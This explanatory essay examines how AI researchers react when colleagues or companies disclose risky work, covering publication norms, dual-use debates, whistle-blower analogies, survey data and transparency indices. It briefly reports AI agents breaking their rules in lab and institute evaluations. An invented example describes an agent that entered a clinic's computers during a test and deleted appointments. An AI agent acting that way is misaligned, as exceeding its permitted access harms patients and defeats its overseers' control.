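# How AI researchers respond when risky work is disclosed: openness norms, hostility and cooperation

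## How AI research is shared and why some of it is called risky

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have a strong habit of sharing their work, and some of that work could cause harm. Suppose a graduate student has built a program that can imitate anyone's voice from a short recording, and tells colleagues that the code will go online next month. Some of them might denounce the plan in public, while others might privately send advice or offer to help test the program for abuse first. It is also possible that nobody would reply. A company that announces a system it thinks too dangerous to release faces the same range of reactions, as does an engineer who reports that an experiment got out of control. The usual reaction matters for later disclosures too, because the next person with something awkward to disclose will have seen how the last one was treated. Biologists, nuclear physicists,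 cryptographers and computer security researchers have all faced versions of this problem.

Colleagues judge an announcement against what they regard as normal, so it helps to know first how AI research ordinarily gets around.

### Papers, code and weights

AI researchers share their work mainly through conference papers. Shevlane describes the usual process in *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, an Oxford doctoral thesis that draws on 42 interviews from 2019 to 2021. Several authors write up an experiment in about eight pages and submit it to a large conference such as NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR. Other researchers judge its scientific merit, and the conference puts accepted papers on its website. NeurIPS (2025) counted 21,575 submissions that year and accepted 5,290. Authors often also post a preprint, a public version that reviewers have not yet approved, on the server arXiv. The NeurIPS (2026)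 handbook for authors and reviewers permits this, partly so that authors can date-stamp their work.

As a rule, reviewers at the 2026 meeting may not reject a submission because it compares badly with a paper that appeared online after 1 March of that year. The rule does not cover comparisons with earlier work.

Anyone may use the ideas in a published paper, and its authors can ask only for a citation. But publications help researchers' careers. Companies advertise research posts for candidates with first-author papers at specific conferences, and universities and corporate labs consider publications when deciding on promotions. A researcher who delays publishing a result for six months to think about misuse may well lose the credit to someone who publishes it first.

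AI researchers put their code on GitHub, a public hosting site, and link to it from the paper; reviewers like to see the link. Sometimes a reader can rerun the code and get much the same model. When that would take weeks and thousands of dollars, Shevlane found, colleagues generally expect the researchers to release the trained model too. In practice, they upload code that defines the model's structure, along with the weights, a very long list of numbers that set the strength of the connections inside the network. Training is the process of finding these numbers, and anyone who has them can run the model and alter it. Researchers are also supposed to share any datasets they make, although Google and Facebook have long kept some of theirs in-house.

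Shevlane calls arrangements like these knowledge-control regimes. The term comes from Stephen Hilgartner, who studied the Human Genome Project. It covers any arrangement, legal or informal, that "allocates entitlements and burdens pertaining to knowledge", including patents, military classification and the confidentiality a therapist owes a patient. If a reader has a right to see the data behind an experiment, the researchers have a duty to hand it over. If a researcher is free to post a preprint, nobody else has a right to prevent it, and a colleague who thinks the work is dangerous can only persuade or apply pressure. Risk to society had no particular role in the regimes Shevlane found in place in 2019.

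### From common findings to common tools

The expectation that scientists share their findings is far older than AI. In its classic statement, *The Normative Structure of Science*, the American sociologist Robert Merton (1942) listed four norms that he took to bind scientists, including "communism", in the sense of common ownership. Under this norm, a discovery belongs to the community, and the discoverer gets recognition and esteem but no special right to use or dispose of it. Merton thought scientists quarrel bitterly over who was first, as they did over Newton's and Leibniz's claims to the calculus, because credit is the only property they have.

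Secrecy violates the norm of openness, and Merton's example was Henry Cavendish, an eighteenth-century English scientist who left important discoveries unpublished. Cavendish had no scheme to profit from them and may simply have been modest. Merton quoted the novelist Aldous Huxley, who admired Cavendish's genius but found such a man "selfish and anti-social". Merton concluded that scientists condemn the suppression of a discovery even when it serves no ulterior motive. If Merton is right, researchers who withhold a result can expect hostility whatever their reason, while those who publish something dangerous are at least following the norm.

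Merton was describing a norm, not measuring behaviour. He inferred it partly from scientists' indignation when someone breaks it, and critics later proposed counter-norms. He also wrote before the atomic bomb, and remarked in a later note that Hiroshima had jarred many more scientists into thinking about the consequences of their work.

Merton had in mind findings such as laws, theories and results. AI researchers extended the norm to working systems, for respectable scientific reasons. They build the thing they study, and the most complete description of a trained model is the model itself. Sharing it lets other people check that it performs as well as its makers say, and build on it. Shevlane complains that models therefore leave the laboratory with a kind of "diplomatic immunity". Reviewers ask whether the results hold up and whether the authors have cited the right papers, which are sensible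 questions about a piece of knowledge but odd ones about a machine that strangers are about to use.

### Dual-use research

Dual-use research has results that can be used for both good and harm. In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) argued that AI is dual-use in the same sense as human intelligence, since some tasks that require intelligence are harmless and others are not. A program that finds weaknesses in software can help people fix them or exploit them. A drone that delivers packages differs little from one that delivers explosives. Brundage and colleagues doubted that researchers could avoid the problem simply by choosing harmless topics, but accepted that some kinds of work might call for special caution.

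Like many sciences, AI is dual-use, but its published work can be unusually easy to use. Someone who reads a paper about a dangerous virus still needs a laboratory, materials and a good deal of skill. A model's weights are a finished tool that needs only a computer to run, though the largest models need an expensive one. The developer also can't take the weights back once people have downloaded them, because deleting the original file doesn't affect the copies, which work just as well.

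Deepfakes were an early test of how well a technique can be contained after it has spread. In late 2017 people began to circulate these videos, many of them pornographic, in which software had swapped one person's face for another's. After heavy press coverage, Reddit and other sites cracked down on the videos and on discussion of the technique. Brundage and colleagues judged that the crackdown had not fully worked but had probably slowed the spread, at least among less sophisticated users.

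A developer can instead keep the weights private and let customers send requests to the model over the internet, as OpenAI did in 2020 with its language model GPT-3. This let OpenAI set rules, watch what people did with the model and step in when they broke the rules, none of which is possible once the weights are public.

People call AI work risky for reasons other than misuse, too. Shevlane borrows a scheme that separates misuse from accidents, where a system does harm its users never intended, and from structural risks, where AI changes the conditions everyone lives under, for example by putting people out of work or strengthening authoritarian governments. Experts also disagree about what AI is. Some see an often defective tool that officials and managers trust too much, while others see a set of abilities on the way to human level and past it. In a 2022 survey of researchers who work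 on language, which Shevlane cites, Julian Michael and colleagues found that 36% thought it plausible that AI could cause a catastrophe on the scale of all-out nuclear war. Because opinions vary this much, people who object to the same release may be worried about different things, and others may not be worried at all.

### First proposals for restraint

AI researchers began to discuss restraint seriously only in the late 2010s. The report by Brundage and colleagues grew out of a workshop at Oxford in February 2017 and had 26 authors, from universities, think tanks, the digital-rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation and OpenAI. Most of it deals with threats, from automated fraud to drone attacks. But Brundage and colleagues also asked whether researchers should sometimes "abstain from or merely delay publishing" findings for security reasons. They pointed to computer security, where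 people who find a serious flaw commonly give the software's makers time to fix it before telling the public.

They listed arrangements to look into but did not recommend a policy. The arrangements were a risk assessment before publication in sensitive areas, access through a central provider who keeps the technical details, and sharing within a circle of trusted organisations. They expected that some researchers would not comply and that a determined, well-funded attacker could steal the code anyway, so restraint would mostly hinder less capable actors. They also expected any such policy to arouse suspicion. They warned that concerns about misuse should not become an excuse for commercially motivated secrecy, and said that anyone who withholds work should publicly explain why.

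Another obstacle they reported was reluctance. Participants at the workshop feared that technical researchers would avoid the subject in case talk of malicious use tarnished the field, cut its funding or brought on early regulation. Shevlane encountered something similar a little later. Most of the researchers he emailed for interviews never answered, and a few declined, saying they did not think about such matters and preferred to get on with their research. Unanswered emails prove little, but indifferent researchers are easy to overlook because they do not join the debate.

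In February 2019 OpenAI put the question to a practical test by holding back the full version of a language model, GPT-2, and researchers divided sharply over it. Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, tried to work out what the two sides were disagreeing about. They started from the Montréal Declaration, a 2018 statement of principles for responsible AI, which asks researchers to restrict access when misuse is likely and dangerous and also asks that AI research stay open to all. A few people, they allowed, may hold openness as a fundamental value and reject any restriction. For most, they suggested, the disagreement comes down to three kinds of belief:

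- beliefs about risks, since misuse can do harm but secrecy can also concentrate power in a few rich laboratories and countries;
- beliefs about efficacy, that is, whether holding work back achieves anything if another group will soon release the same thing, or whether even a short delay gives time to build defences;
- beliefs about future needs, since someone who expects much more dangerous systems soon has reason to practise restraint on today's harmless ones.

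Whittlestone and Ovadya offered this as a hypothesis and did not test it with a survey. It is still useful because evidence could in principle change people's minds on all three points, whereas a clash of basic values would leave little to discuss.

They then set out five questions that any change in publication norms would have to answer: what options there are for releasing research, when researchers should use each one, what process should govern the decision, who should take part in it, and who should manage and pay for all this. They divided the first question into what researchers release, when, and to whom. Complete openness had never been standard practice. They observed that few researchers or laboratories always published a system that others could run, and that many left out details needed for a straightforward replication, often for practical or commercial reasons. Researchers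 were already choosing how much to share, but unlike biologists and security researchers, they had no settled procedure for making that choice on grounds of safety.

Conferences have since built part of one. In 2020 NeurIPS began to review papers on ethical grounds and asked authors to discuss the possible social consequences of their work. Ethics reviewers looked at 13 papers that year, when the programme had nearly 2,000, and the conference rejected four. Some researchers protested that the vast majority of papers had no such consequences, and the organisers weakened the requirement the next year. By 2025 NeurIPS had 641 ethics reviewers and 21,921 technical ones. The 2026 handbook asks authors to release models with a high risk of misuse only with safeguards, such as a code of conduct for users, and in extreme cases the programme chairs can reject a paper on ethical grounds however good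 the science is. NeurIPS also tells reviewers that authors who are open about possible harms should generally be "rewarded rather than punished", probably because the organisers think some reviewers might otherwise punish them.

### Who makes up the community

University researchers still write most AI papers. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual collection of statistics, puts the academic share of AI publications in 2024 at 68%, against 11% for industry. Company researchers go to the same conferences and for years behaved much like academics; at NeurIPS in 2020, Google had more papers than any university group. Independent programmers are harder to count. GitHub held about 5.6 million AI projects in 2025, but only about 207,000 had at least ten "stars", the site's mark of approval. AI safety researchers, who try to make systems do what their designers and users intend without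 causing unintended harm, work in universities, companies and non-profits.

Companies control most of the strongest systems, mainly because of cost. During the 2010s large technology firms set up research laboratories and gave their scientists unusual freedom to publish, perhaps for prestige or to have experts at hand when AI became profitable. Then researchers found that bigger models worked better. Training GPT-3 in 2020 cost an estimated $5 million in computing alone, which few university groups could afford, and OpenAI, by then a for-profit company, sold access to it as a product. One of Shevlane's interviewees said of the new balance of power, "Leverage in this space is being attached to a big computer." Of the notable models that Stanford HAI lists for 2025, 87 came from industry and one from academia. (The list is hand-picked, but the gap is too wide to be explained by the selection.)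 The companies also share less than they did. In 2020 about half of notable models came with open training code; in 2025 the developers of 80 out of 95 kept the code private. Merton had already noticed that his norm conflicts with treating technology as private property.

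## What counts as disclosure, hostility and cooperation

Companies that keep their code private still tell outsiders a good deal about their systems. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes between openness about source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals. A developer can be open about some of these and not others. One company might describe what its new model can do without releasing it, while another might publish its goals years before it has any capabilities to describe. Other researchers would be reacting to quite different information in each case, so it makes little sense to count their reactions together.

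### Four kinds of disclosure

Developers disclose risky work when they tell people outside the project about it, whether or not those people get to see the work itself. They may disclose:

1. A system that they hold back. They say that it exists, and usually what it can do, but keep some or all of it, as OpenAI did with GPT-2.
2. A project that they have not finished. Outsiders hear of a plan or a half-built system. A plan to put a finished program online next month belongs here too, because the step that worries people is still to come.
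3. Finished work that they publish in full, usually with its code, data or weights.
4. A danger or accident in their own work. Lemieux and Abouzeid (2026), in *Deviant Machines*, a criminological study of AI agents that broke their rules, draw heavily on incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic reported themselves.

The kinds of disclosure differ in what a response can still achieve. Colleagues who hear of an unfinished project can hope to stop or change it. Once the weights are public they can't, and anger at the developer is then mainly a warning to the next one. A developer who holds a system back can reverse that decision at any time, so people have a reason to keep arguing about it. After an accident, the most urgent task is usually repair, and outsiders who want to help need facts that only the developer has.

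A single project can involve all four kinds of disclosure. A laboratory might announce a plan in January, hold back the finished model in June, publish it in December and report an accident the following spring. These are best treated as four separate disclosures, because colleagues who were helpful when the plan was announced may be furious when the model is published.

When a journalist or a rival breaks the news, the makers have disclosed nothing, so the reaction is poor evidence of how colleagues treat candour. An in-between case occurred in 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported that agents had misbehaved in its own evaluations. The institute was reporting its own accident, since it had set up the tests and given the agents internet access, but the underlying models came from Anthropic and OpenAI.

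### Sorting responses by their effect

It is better to classify responses by their effect on the person or organisation that made the disclosure than by their tone, which doesn't reliably show whether a response is useful or damaging. A hostile response harms the discloser, through anything from public ridicule to a boycott, dismissal or legal action. A cooperative response helps the discloser or joins in reducing the risk. A curt private email listing flaws in a safety plan is cooperative, and so is a rival's decision to hold back a similar model, even if the rival dislikes the company that went first. If nobody in the research community does anything of consequence, the response is indifference.

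"Hostile" in this sense is not a term of blame. Some disclosers have behaved recklessly and deserve what they get.

Almost any unwelcome reaction harms the discloser in some way, so the definition of hostility needs a threshold. American employment law has a serviceable one, from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Burlington Northern v. White* (2006). After a forklift operator complained of discrimination, a railway moved her to dirtier and more arduous track work and suspended her for 37 days without pay. The railway argued that both jobs fell under the same job description and that she had eventually received her back pay, but the Court upheld the verdict against it. The Court held that retaliation is treatment that might well have "dissuaded a reasonable worker" from complaining. Petty slights and bad manners normally fall short of that, but the justices declined to list forbidden acts because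 so much depends on circumstances. For example, a supervisor's failure to invite an employee to lunch is a petty slight, but it may well be retaliation if the lunch is a weekly training session that matters for the employee's advancement.

Applied to AI research, the test is whether a reasonable researcher in the same position might have kept quiet had they known what would follow. The standard is a reasonable researcher because some people shrug off abuse that would silence most of their colleagues, and a few regard any sceptical question as persecution. Threats can also deter people from speaking up. *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), which protects people who report breaches of EU law that they learn of through their work, prohibits threats of retaliation and attempts at it, as well as dismissal, demotion and the transfer of duties.

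The test does not transfer perfectly, though. Suppose a researcher publishes an alarming result and a colleague shows, courteously and in detail, that it rests on a programming error. The researcher loses standing and may wish they had not published. If that made the rebuttal hostile, every effective criticism would be hostile. So for a response to count as hostile, the harm must also come from something other than the force of the argument, such as insults, exclusion or a threat to someone's livelihood. Some cases remain hard even with this condition, as when five hundred people each post one civil objection. They have only criticised, but together they may make the discloser's week unbearable.

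A warmly worded response can still be hostile, as two invented cases show. In the first, a researcher describes a plan for a persuasive chatbot to a foundation and asks for money. The foundation replies with a warm letter saying that it prefers to fund other things. This refusal is not hostile, because the foundation had promised nothing and the researcher is no worse off than before. In the second case, the researcher already has a grant from the foundation, which cancels it because of the chatbot in an equally warm letter. This response is hostile, because the researcher loses existing funding and two people lose their jobs.

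In the second case, a well-known professor jokes online that a young scientist's new program is "a gift to every stalker in the country". The professor means little by it and soon forgets it. But the joke spreads, a university withdraws a job offer, and the scientist leaves the field. The response was hostile in its effect, although nobody meant to end a career. If the target had been a famous laboratory with a press office, the same joke would probably have been a petty slight.

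### What people are hostile to

Hostile responders may object to the work itself, to its disclosure or to the decision to withhold it. A developer who wants to avoid hostility needs to know which, because the remedies conflict. A company that announces a powerful model but doesn't release it can face criticism both from people who think the model should not exist and from people who object to withholding it. Releasing the model to satisfy the second group would anger the first, who want less of it in circulation.

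Critics attack the withholding of research for reasons that have little to do with the risk, and they may have no objection to the research or its announcement. According to Whittlestone and Ovadya, some opponents of OpenAI's decision on GPT-2 thought it was futile or suspected a bid for publicity. Brundage and colleagues had already warned against using the risk of misuse as an excuse for commercial secrecy. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Publication Norms for Responsible AI* (2020) adds that interested parties could suppress research that exposes a model's risks, or exaggerate the potential harm of projects by marginalised researchers in order to block them.

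Hostility to the act of disclosing is the hardest to identify, because people who resent a disclosure can usually find fault with the work as well. Lawmakers have faced the same problem in protecting whistle-blowers. Under European Union rules, harm to a worker counts as retaliation only if the report prompted it and it was unjustified. Because that would be hard for the worker to prove, a court presumes retaliation once the worker shows that they reported a breach and then suffered harm. Whoever caused the harm must then prove that they had justified grounds.

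When researchers disclose an accident and their colleagues react angrily, it often helps to imagine that a journalist had uncovered it instead. If the colleagues would have been just as angry, they were angry about the accident rather than the disclosure. Colleagues who would have been satisfied by a full release were objecting to information being withheld.

A third invented case shows why it matters what a hostile response is aimed at. A company reports that one of its agents, during a test, got into a clinic's computers and deleted some appointments. A patient who missed treatment as a result sues. The lawsuit is hostile because legal action is costly. But the patient is not part of the research community and is suing, reasonably, over the lost treatment, so the case is not evidence of how AI researchers treat colleagues who disclose risky work.

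It may still discourage people from admitting mistakes, since without the report the patient might never have known whom to sue. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, describes evidence of this in cyber insurance. Policyholders and insurers sometimes prefer lawyers to safety engineers, and they suppress investigation findings to avoid creating evidence of negligence.

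The European Union's aviation rules in *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014) offer a partial answer. They define a "just culture" as one in which nobody punishes front-line staff for actions or decisions that fit their experience and training, but gross negligence, wilful violations and destructive acts remain punishable. ERA (2022), the EU's railway agency, uses the same definition. A pilot can therefore report an honest mistake without being punished for it, but one who reports having flown drunk can still be punished. This standard is harder to apply to AI accidents because people often disagree about whether a mistake was honest. For example, if a company gives an agent internet access and an accident follows, the company may say it didn't expect the result, while critics may consider the decision negligent.

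### What "typical" could mean

Whether hostility is typical depends partly on what one counts. Hostility could be the response in most cases, the response of most people within a case, or the response that decides the outcome. Whistle-blowing researchers have long argued over a similar question. In *Whistle-Blowing*, Near and Miceli (1996) asked whether most whistle-blowers suffer retaliation, and thought that myths about the subject survived partly because researchers in different fields did not combine their findings.

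The best figures on what happens in most cases come from the US Merit Systems Protection Board (MSPB), which hears appeals from federal employees and also surveys them. *Blowing the Whistle* (2011) reports the results of the MSPB's 2010 survey, which about 42,000 employees answered. Among those who had reported wrongdoing and been identified, the most common answer, at 44.0%, was that nothing had happened to them as a result. An unhappy supervisor was reported by 28.6%, an actual reprisal by 21.6%, and credit from management by 7.1%. These answers overlap. On a slightly different question that covered both reprisals and threats, 36.2% said they had experienced one or the other.

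These are employees' perceptions, and most people who had lost their jobs would have dropped out of the sample. Federal employees also mostly report other people's misconduct, whereas AI developers usually disclose their own work, so the percentages don't apply directly to AI research.

Within one case, a few people who post often can be mistaken for the majority. Suppose a small company announces that it is training a model to find flaws in software. In public, 140 people ask questions or argue against the plan, 40 offer to help with testing and 20 post insults. Only a tenth of the responders are hostile. But if each of the 20 posts fifteen insults and everyone else writes once, 300 of the 480 messages are insults, and the company's staff will remember the response as mostly abuse.

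Something like this happens on social media generally. In *Americans overestimate how many social media users post harmful content*, Lee, Neumann and colleagues (2025) asked Americans what share of active Reddit accounts had posted a severely toxic comment over 18 months. The average guess was about 41%. Counting only comments that nine in ten people would find toxic, the true figure was 3.1%, although those accounts produced a third of all content on the site. Under a much looser definition, the true share rose to 33% and most of the overestimate disappeared. Reddit users are not AI researchers, and the study measured language rather than consequences, but it is a good reason to count people and messages separately.

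Neither count necessarily matches the outcome. If the cloud provider that rents computers to the small company cancels the contract, the project stops, and one hostile response has had more effect than 40 offers of help. If a university instead lends the company a cluster of machines, the insults hardly matter. The same case is mostly critical when counting people, mostly hostile when counting messages, and either hostile or cooperative in its result, depending on one late decision. Most people who heard the announcement did nothing, so if they are counted too, the typical response was indifference.

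Rare hostile responses can also affect people outside the case. In a 1980 survey, most federal employees who disclosed information had suffered no ill effects, but about one in five of those whose identity became known said they had suffered or been threatened with reprisal. The MSPB's *Blowing the Whistle in the Federal Government* (1984) warned that these reports could have a "chilling effect" on others that outweighed the better experience of the majority.

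### Cases that never reach the record

Even a careful count can be misleading if the cases that become public differ from those that don't. Journalists are more likely to cover disputes, and private advice usually stays unknown unless someone mentions it later. If 20 of 100 risky disclosures met hostility and 80 met quiet help, and the press covered 90% of the hostile cases and 10% of the others, it would report 18 cases of hostility and 8 of help.

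| Response | Disclosures | Share the press covers | Cases in the public record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostility | 20 | 90% | 18 |
| Quiet help | 80 | 10% | 8 |
| Total | 100 | | 26 |

Of the 26 cases in the public record, 18 are hostile, so anyone who studies it concludes that 69% of disclosures meet hostility. The true figure is 20%. No journalist has reported anything false, but hostile cases are overrepresented in the record, so reading the 26 cases more closely will not correct the estimate.

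The odds of hostility in the record equal the true odds multiplied by the ratio of the coverage rate for hostile cases to the rate for other cases. Here the true odds are 20 to 80, or 1 to 4, and the press is nine times as likely to cover a hostile case, so the recorded odds are 9 to 4, or about 69% hostile. Someone who knew the ratio could divide by it to recover the true odds. In practice nobody knows it, and a wrong guess can change the estimate a lot. Someone who guessed three instead of nine would infer a true rate of about 43% instead of 20%.

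Ignored disclosures widen the gap between the recorded and true rates of hostility. If the example included 50 more announcements that nobody answered, and the press mentioned one of them, the true rate would fall from 20% to 13%, but the recorded rate would fall only from 69% to 67%. The example treats hostility as public, though some of it is hidden. A hiring committee that drops a candidate over a controversial paper seldom gives the reason, and the candidate may never learn it. If hidden hostility is common, the record overstates hostility by less than in the example, or even understates it.

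A second gap comes from projects that researchers never disclosed because they feared the response. Suppose there were 40 such projects in addition to the original 100 disclosures. If the researchers judged correctly and 30 of the 40 would have met hostility, the rate with full disclosure would have been 50 of 140, or 36%. The actual disclosures would then understate the community's hostility, because the people with most to fear kept quiet. But the researchers may have wrongly assumed that a few notorious quarrels were typical. If only 8 of the 40 would have met hostility, the rate stays at 20% and their silence was mostly unnecessary.

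Surveys show that fear keeps some employees quiet. The CFA Institute's *Retaliation against Whistle-Blowers* (2012) describes a 2011 survey in which 46% of US workers who had seen wrongdoing and not reported it gave fear of retaliation as a reason. Employees may also stay quiet because they expect their report to be ignored. According to the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, 69% of federal employees who knew of misconduct in 1983 did not report it, and their main reason, given by 53%, was that nothing would be done. In the MSPB's 2010 survey, employees also cared more about whether their agency would act on a report than about unpleasant consequences for themselves. AI companies have commercial reasons for silence as well, so an unannounced project is not in itself evidence of fear.

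The gap is especially awkward for accidents, because outsiders can often learn of them only through disclosure. Lemieux and Abouzeid describe their collection of incidents as "selected by disclosure" and do not use it to estimate how often agents misbehave. The collection also can't be used to estimate how many developers had an accident and did not disclose it.

Because the totals are so uncertain, it is important to examine each case in the same way. One needs to know who disclosed what, and which of the four kinds of disclosure it was. One also needs to know who responded, because the groups within the research community often disagree, and a journalist or an injured patient belongs to none of them. How much the response harmed the discloser separates hostility from criticism, and whether it was aimed at the work, the disclosure or the withholding shows what provoked it. To see what changed,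 one should ask whether the release went ahead, whether anyone fixed the flaw, and what the discloser did the next time there was something awkward to report.

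## How strongly AI researchers hold to openness

Colleagues are more likely to resent a developer who holds back a model if they think the developer owed it to them. In the autumn of 2019, while OpenAI was still releasing GPT-2 in stages, a team based mainly at Cornell and Oxford asked AI researchers how much sharing they expected of one another. Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021) reported the results in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. The results now describe an earlier period, but few surveys have covered publication norms in as much detail.

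### What researchers said in 2019

Zhang and colleagues emailed 3,030 people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, and 524 of them (17%) filled in at least part of the questionnaire. The team then compared respondents with a random sample of 446 non-respondents. Respondents were more often academics (80% against 68%) and PhD students (33% against 20%), and they had weaker citation records. The team saw no alarming bias in this, but the sample leans towards people early in their careers. It also leaves out people who build AI systems without publishing at the top conferences, including most independent programmers and many product engineers.

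Each respondent saw three parts of a research project, drawn at random from a list of seven, and said how openly researchers should share them. The scale ran from "it doesn't matter" to "it must be shared every time". For a high-level description of the methods, 84% chose the strictest answer, compared with 22% for the trained model.

In addition to the respondents in the second figure, another 31% said that researchers need a very strong reason not to share the model, so slightly more than half put the burden of proof on whoever withholds it. About a fifth thought that sharing it was preferable, optional or unimportant. Average answers for code and training data also fell between encouraging researchers to share and demanding a very strong reason if they don't. Merton's norm still seems to hold almost fully for findings and more weakly for tools. A developer who held back a model in 2019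 could expect most colleagues to listen to the reason, though many would want it to be a good one.

The survey didn't ask why people made exceptions. Some may have been thinking of misuse, and others of the cost of hosting large files or their employer's commercial interests. Zhang and colleagues found no significant difference between academic and industry researchers on these questions.

They also asked about "pre-publication review", which they defined as a strong institutional norm or policy of discussing the ethics of publishing work that has some chance of doing harm. The lead and senior authors would take part in the discussion, which would last at least an hour and could change the outcome, for example by leading them to leave part of the work unpublished. Taking into account the time this would take researchers, 20% strongly agreed and 39% somewhat agreed that institutions should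 do this, a total of 59%. The question offered "I don't know" but no neutral answer, which may have led some lukewarm people to choose "somewhat agree".

Support for review is compatible with support for openness, since someone can believe both that models should normally be public and that their makers should think before releasing them. The respondents endorsed a discussion in which the authors have a say, and they might have felt differently about a committee of outsiders with a veto. Those who knew more about AI safety, or wanted the field to give it higher priority, were more likely to support review.

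### Weapons work and Project Maven

The same questionnaire tested how researchers might react to a project they disliked. It described three kinds of government work: lethal autonomous weapons, which can pick targets and fire on their own once a person has activated them; surveillance tools for intelligence agencies; and software to help the military store and transport supplies. Each respondent saw two of the three and said whether researchers in their country should work on them. Those opposed then ticked the actions they would take if their own organisation took up the work.

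| | Autonomous weapons | Surveillance | Logistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly oppose researchers doing the work | 58.2% | 20.1% | 6.0% |
| Would avoid working on the project | 54.8% | 29.4% | 10.3% |
| Would sign a petition | 45.0% | 24.6% | 7.5% |
| Would resign or threaten to resign | 30.9% | 10.7% | 2.5% |
| Would speak out publicly | 25.3% | 14.2% | 3.2% |

The percentages are shares of everyone who saw the question, including people who did not object to the work. Among only those who opposed autonomous weapons, 42% said they would resign or threaten to resign, and fewer than 1% said they would do nothing.

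Resignations and public denunciations harm the employer, so they count as hostile responses here, but quietly avoiding a project usually does not. Respondents could select any number of actions, and the milder ones were more popular. About half said they would tell a superior that they were worried about weapons work, twice as many as would speak out publicly under their own names. The questions covered only respondents' own employers, so they do not show how many would act against another institution, as researchers did when they announced a boycott of the South Korean university KAIST in 2018.

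Distrust of the military probably explains part of the opposition. Respondents working in the United States rated their trust in the US military to shape advanced AI in the public interest at 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 3. The American public rated it at 1.56 on a similar question a year earlier. But on average, researchers very weakly supported the logistics work, even though it also had a military customer.

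The 31% is a poor forecast of how many researchers would resign. Respondents could choose that answer without giving up a salary or a work visa, and it covered threatening to resign as well as resigning. People who would in practice stay and complain may also prefer to think of themselves as people who would leave.

The comparison between projects is more reliable. Respondents chose from the same options for all three, so any habit of exaggerating should have inflated all three sets of figures. Exaggeration alone is unlikely to explain the gap between 31% for weapons and 2.5% for logistics.

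Even a weak forecast might worry an employer. If only one in ten of the researchers who said they would resign or threaten to resign followed through, that would still be about 3% of researchers, and a laboratory that competes for scarce staff would notice. Google had already faced similar opposition from a minority of its staff. In 2018 more than 3,000 employees, from a workforce in the tens of thousands, signed a petition against its contract with the US Department of Defense for Project Maven, which uses computer vision to support military operations. Google then decided not to renew the contract.

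Zhang and colleagues asked their respondents about that decision. About 59% supported it, 38% of them strongly, while 9% opposed it and most of the rest took no side. The question mentioned that some employees had raised ethical concerns, which may have increased support. It was also about a company that had already backed down. An organisation that has always done military work will have hired people who don't mind it, and might face very little protest.

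### Newer surveys

The closest update is a much larger survey from University College London. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analysed answers from 4,260 researchers found through arXiv preprints. The team sent 99,516 invitations in summer 2024 and had a response rate of 7.6%. More than three-quarters of the respondents worked in universities or research organisations, and the survey was available only in English.

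Most respondents to the 2024 survey agreed that advanced AI models should be open source. In 2019, only 22% insisted on sharing the trained model, but that is a much stronger position than agreeing with the 2024 statement. Another 31% said in 2019 that one needs a very strong reason to withhold a model, and they would probably have agreed with the 2024 statement too. Together, the two groups were already a majority, so the surveys are compatible with no change in opinion.

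O'Donovan and colleagues deliberately left "open source" undefined, and people in the field use the phrase for different things. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition for software, has also published one for AI. It requires that anyone may use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose, and that the developer describe the training data in sufficient detail. Many developers release the weights and little else. Smith, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI*, review complaints of "open-washing", in which companies call a system open while withholding what outsiders would need to examine it. Participants from several sectors at the paper's workshop disagreed over whether openness was a goal in itself or a means to other goals. Whittlestone and Ovadya had guessed that few people hold it as a fundamental value. The workshop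 suggests that some people do, though it was far too small to show how many.

Two-thirds of the respondents in 2024 also agreed that the people who create AI systems should be responsible for the systems' real-world effects. That view is awkward to combine with support for open models, because developers who publish a model's weights can't control what anyone does with them. When O'Donovan and colleagues asked what one thing worried people most about AI, the most common category of answer was malicious use, at 11%. Existential risk, meaning the fear that advanced AI could cause catastrophic or irreversible harm, accounted for 3%. Perhaps many researchers think that the law should deal with misuse after release, or that secrecy would do little to stop it.

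The survey is less informative about military work. Researchers clearly wanted more government funding for AI in healthcare and education, and were much less enthusiastic about funding military AI. That fits the answers from 2019, but it doesn't show what they would do if their employer signed a weapons contract.

Public statements are more polarised than the surveys. In October 2023 Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, and Columbia University organised an open letter stating that in AI safety "openness is an antidote not a poison". More than 1,800 people signed it, according to *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025). That year Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could destroy humanity, called open-sourcing "sheer catastrophe". People who sign letters and give interviews have strong opinions, so their statements don't show what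 the typical researcher thinks. They are also the people a developer is most likely to hear from after an announcement.

### What companies disclose

Even if industry researchers were as keen on sharing as academics, their employers have not been. The best measurements come from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a project based largely at Stanford. It scores AI companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company discloses how much computing power it used to train its main model. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the scores rose sharply and then fell.

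| Edition | Companies | Average score | Where the information came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | Public sources |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | Reports that the companies wrote |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | Reports from seven companies; public sources for the other six |

These averages are hard to compare across years because the index's method changed. The rise in 2024 came largely from the index team asking companies to fill in reports, which led them to disclose new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. For 2025, the team rewrote the indicators, made several of them harder to satisfy, and added companies that had never taken part, including xAI, which scored 14. Stanford University (2025) said readers should keep the new criteria in mind when comparing the years.

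But part of the decline is real. In 2024 the Israeli company AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training. In 2025 it disclosed none of them, yet it was still among the three highest scorers. Between the 2024 and 2025 editions, OpenAI lost 14 points, Meta 29 and Mistral 37, while Amazon, Anthropic and Google lost between 2 and 6. New criteria alone would not obviously have lowered some companies' scores so much more than others'. Of the six companies in all three editions, Meta and OpenAI had the highest scores in 2023 and the lowest in 2025.

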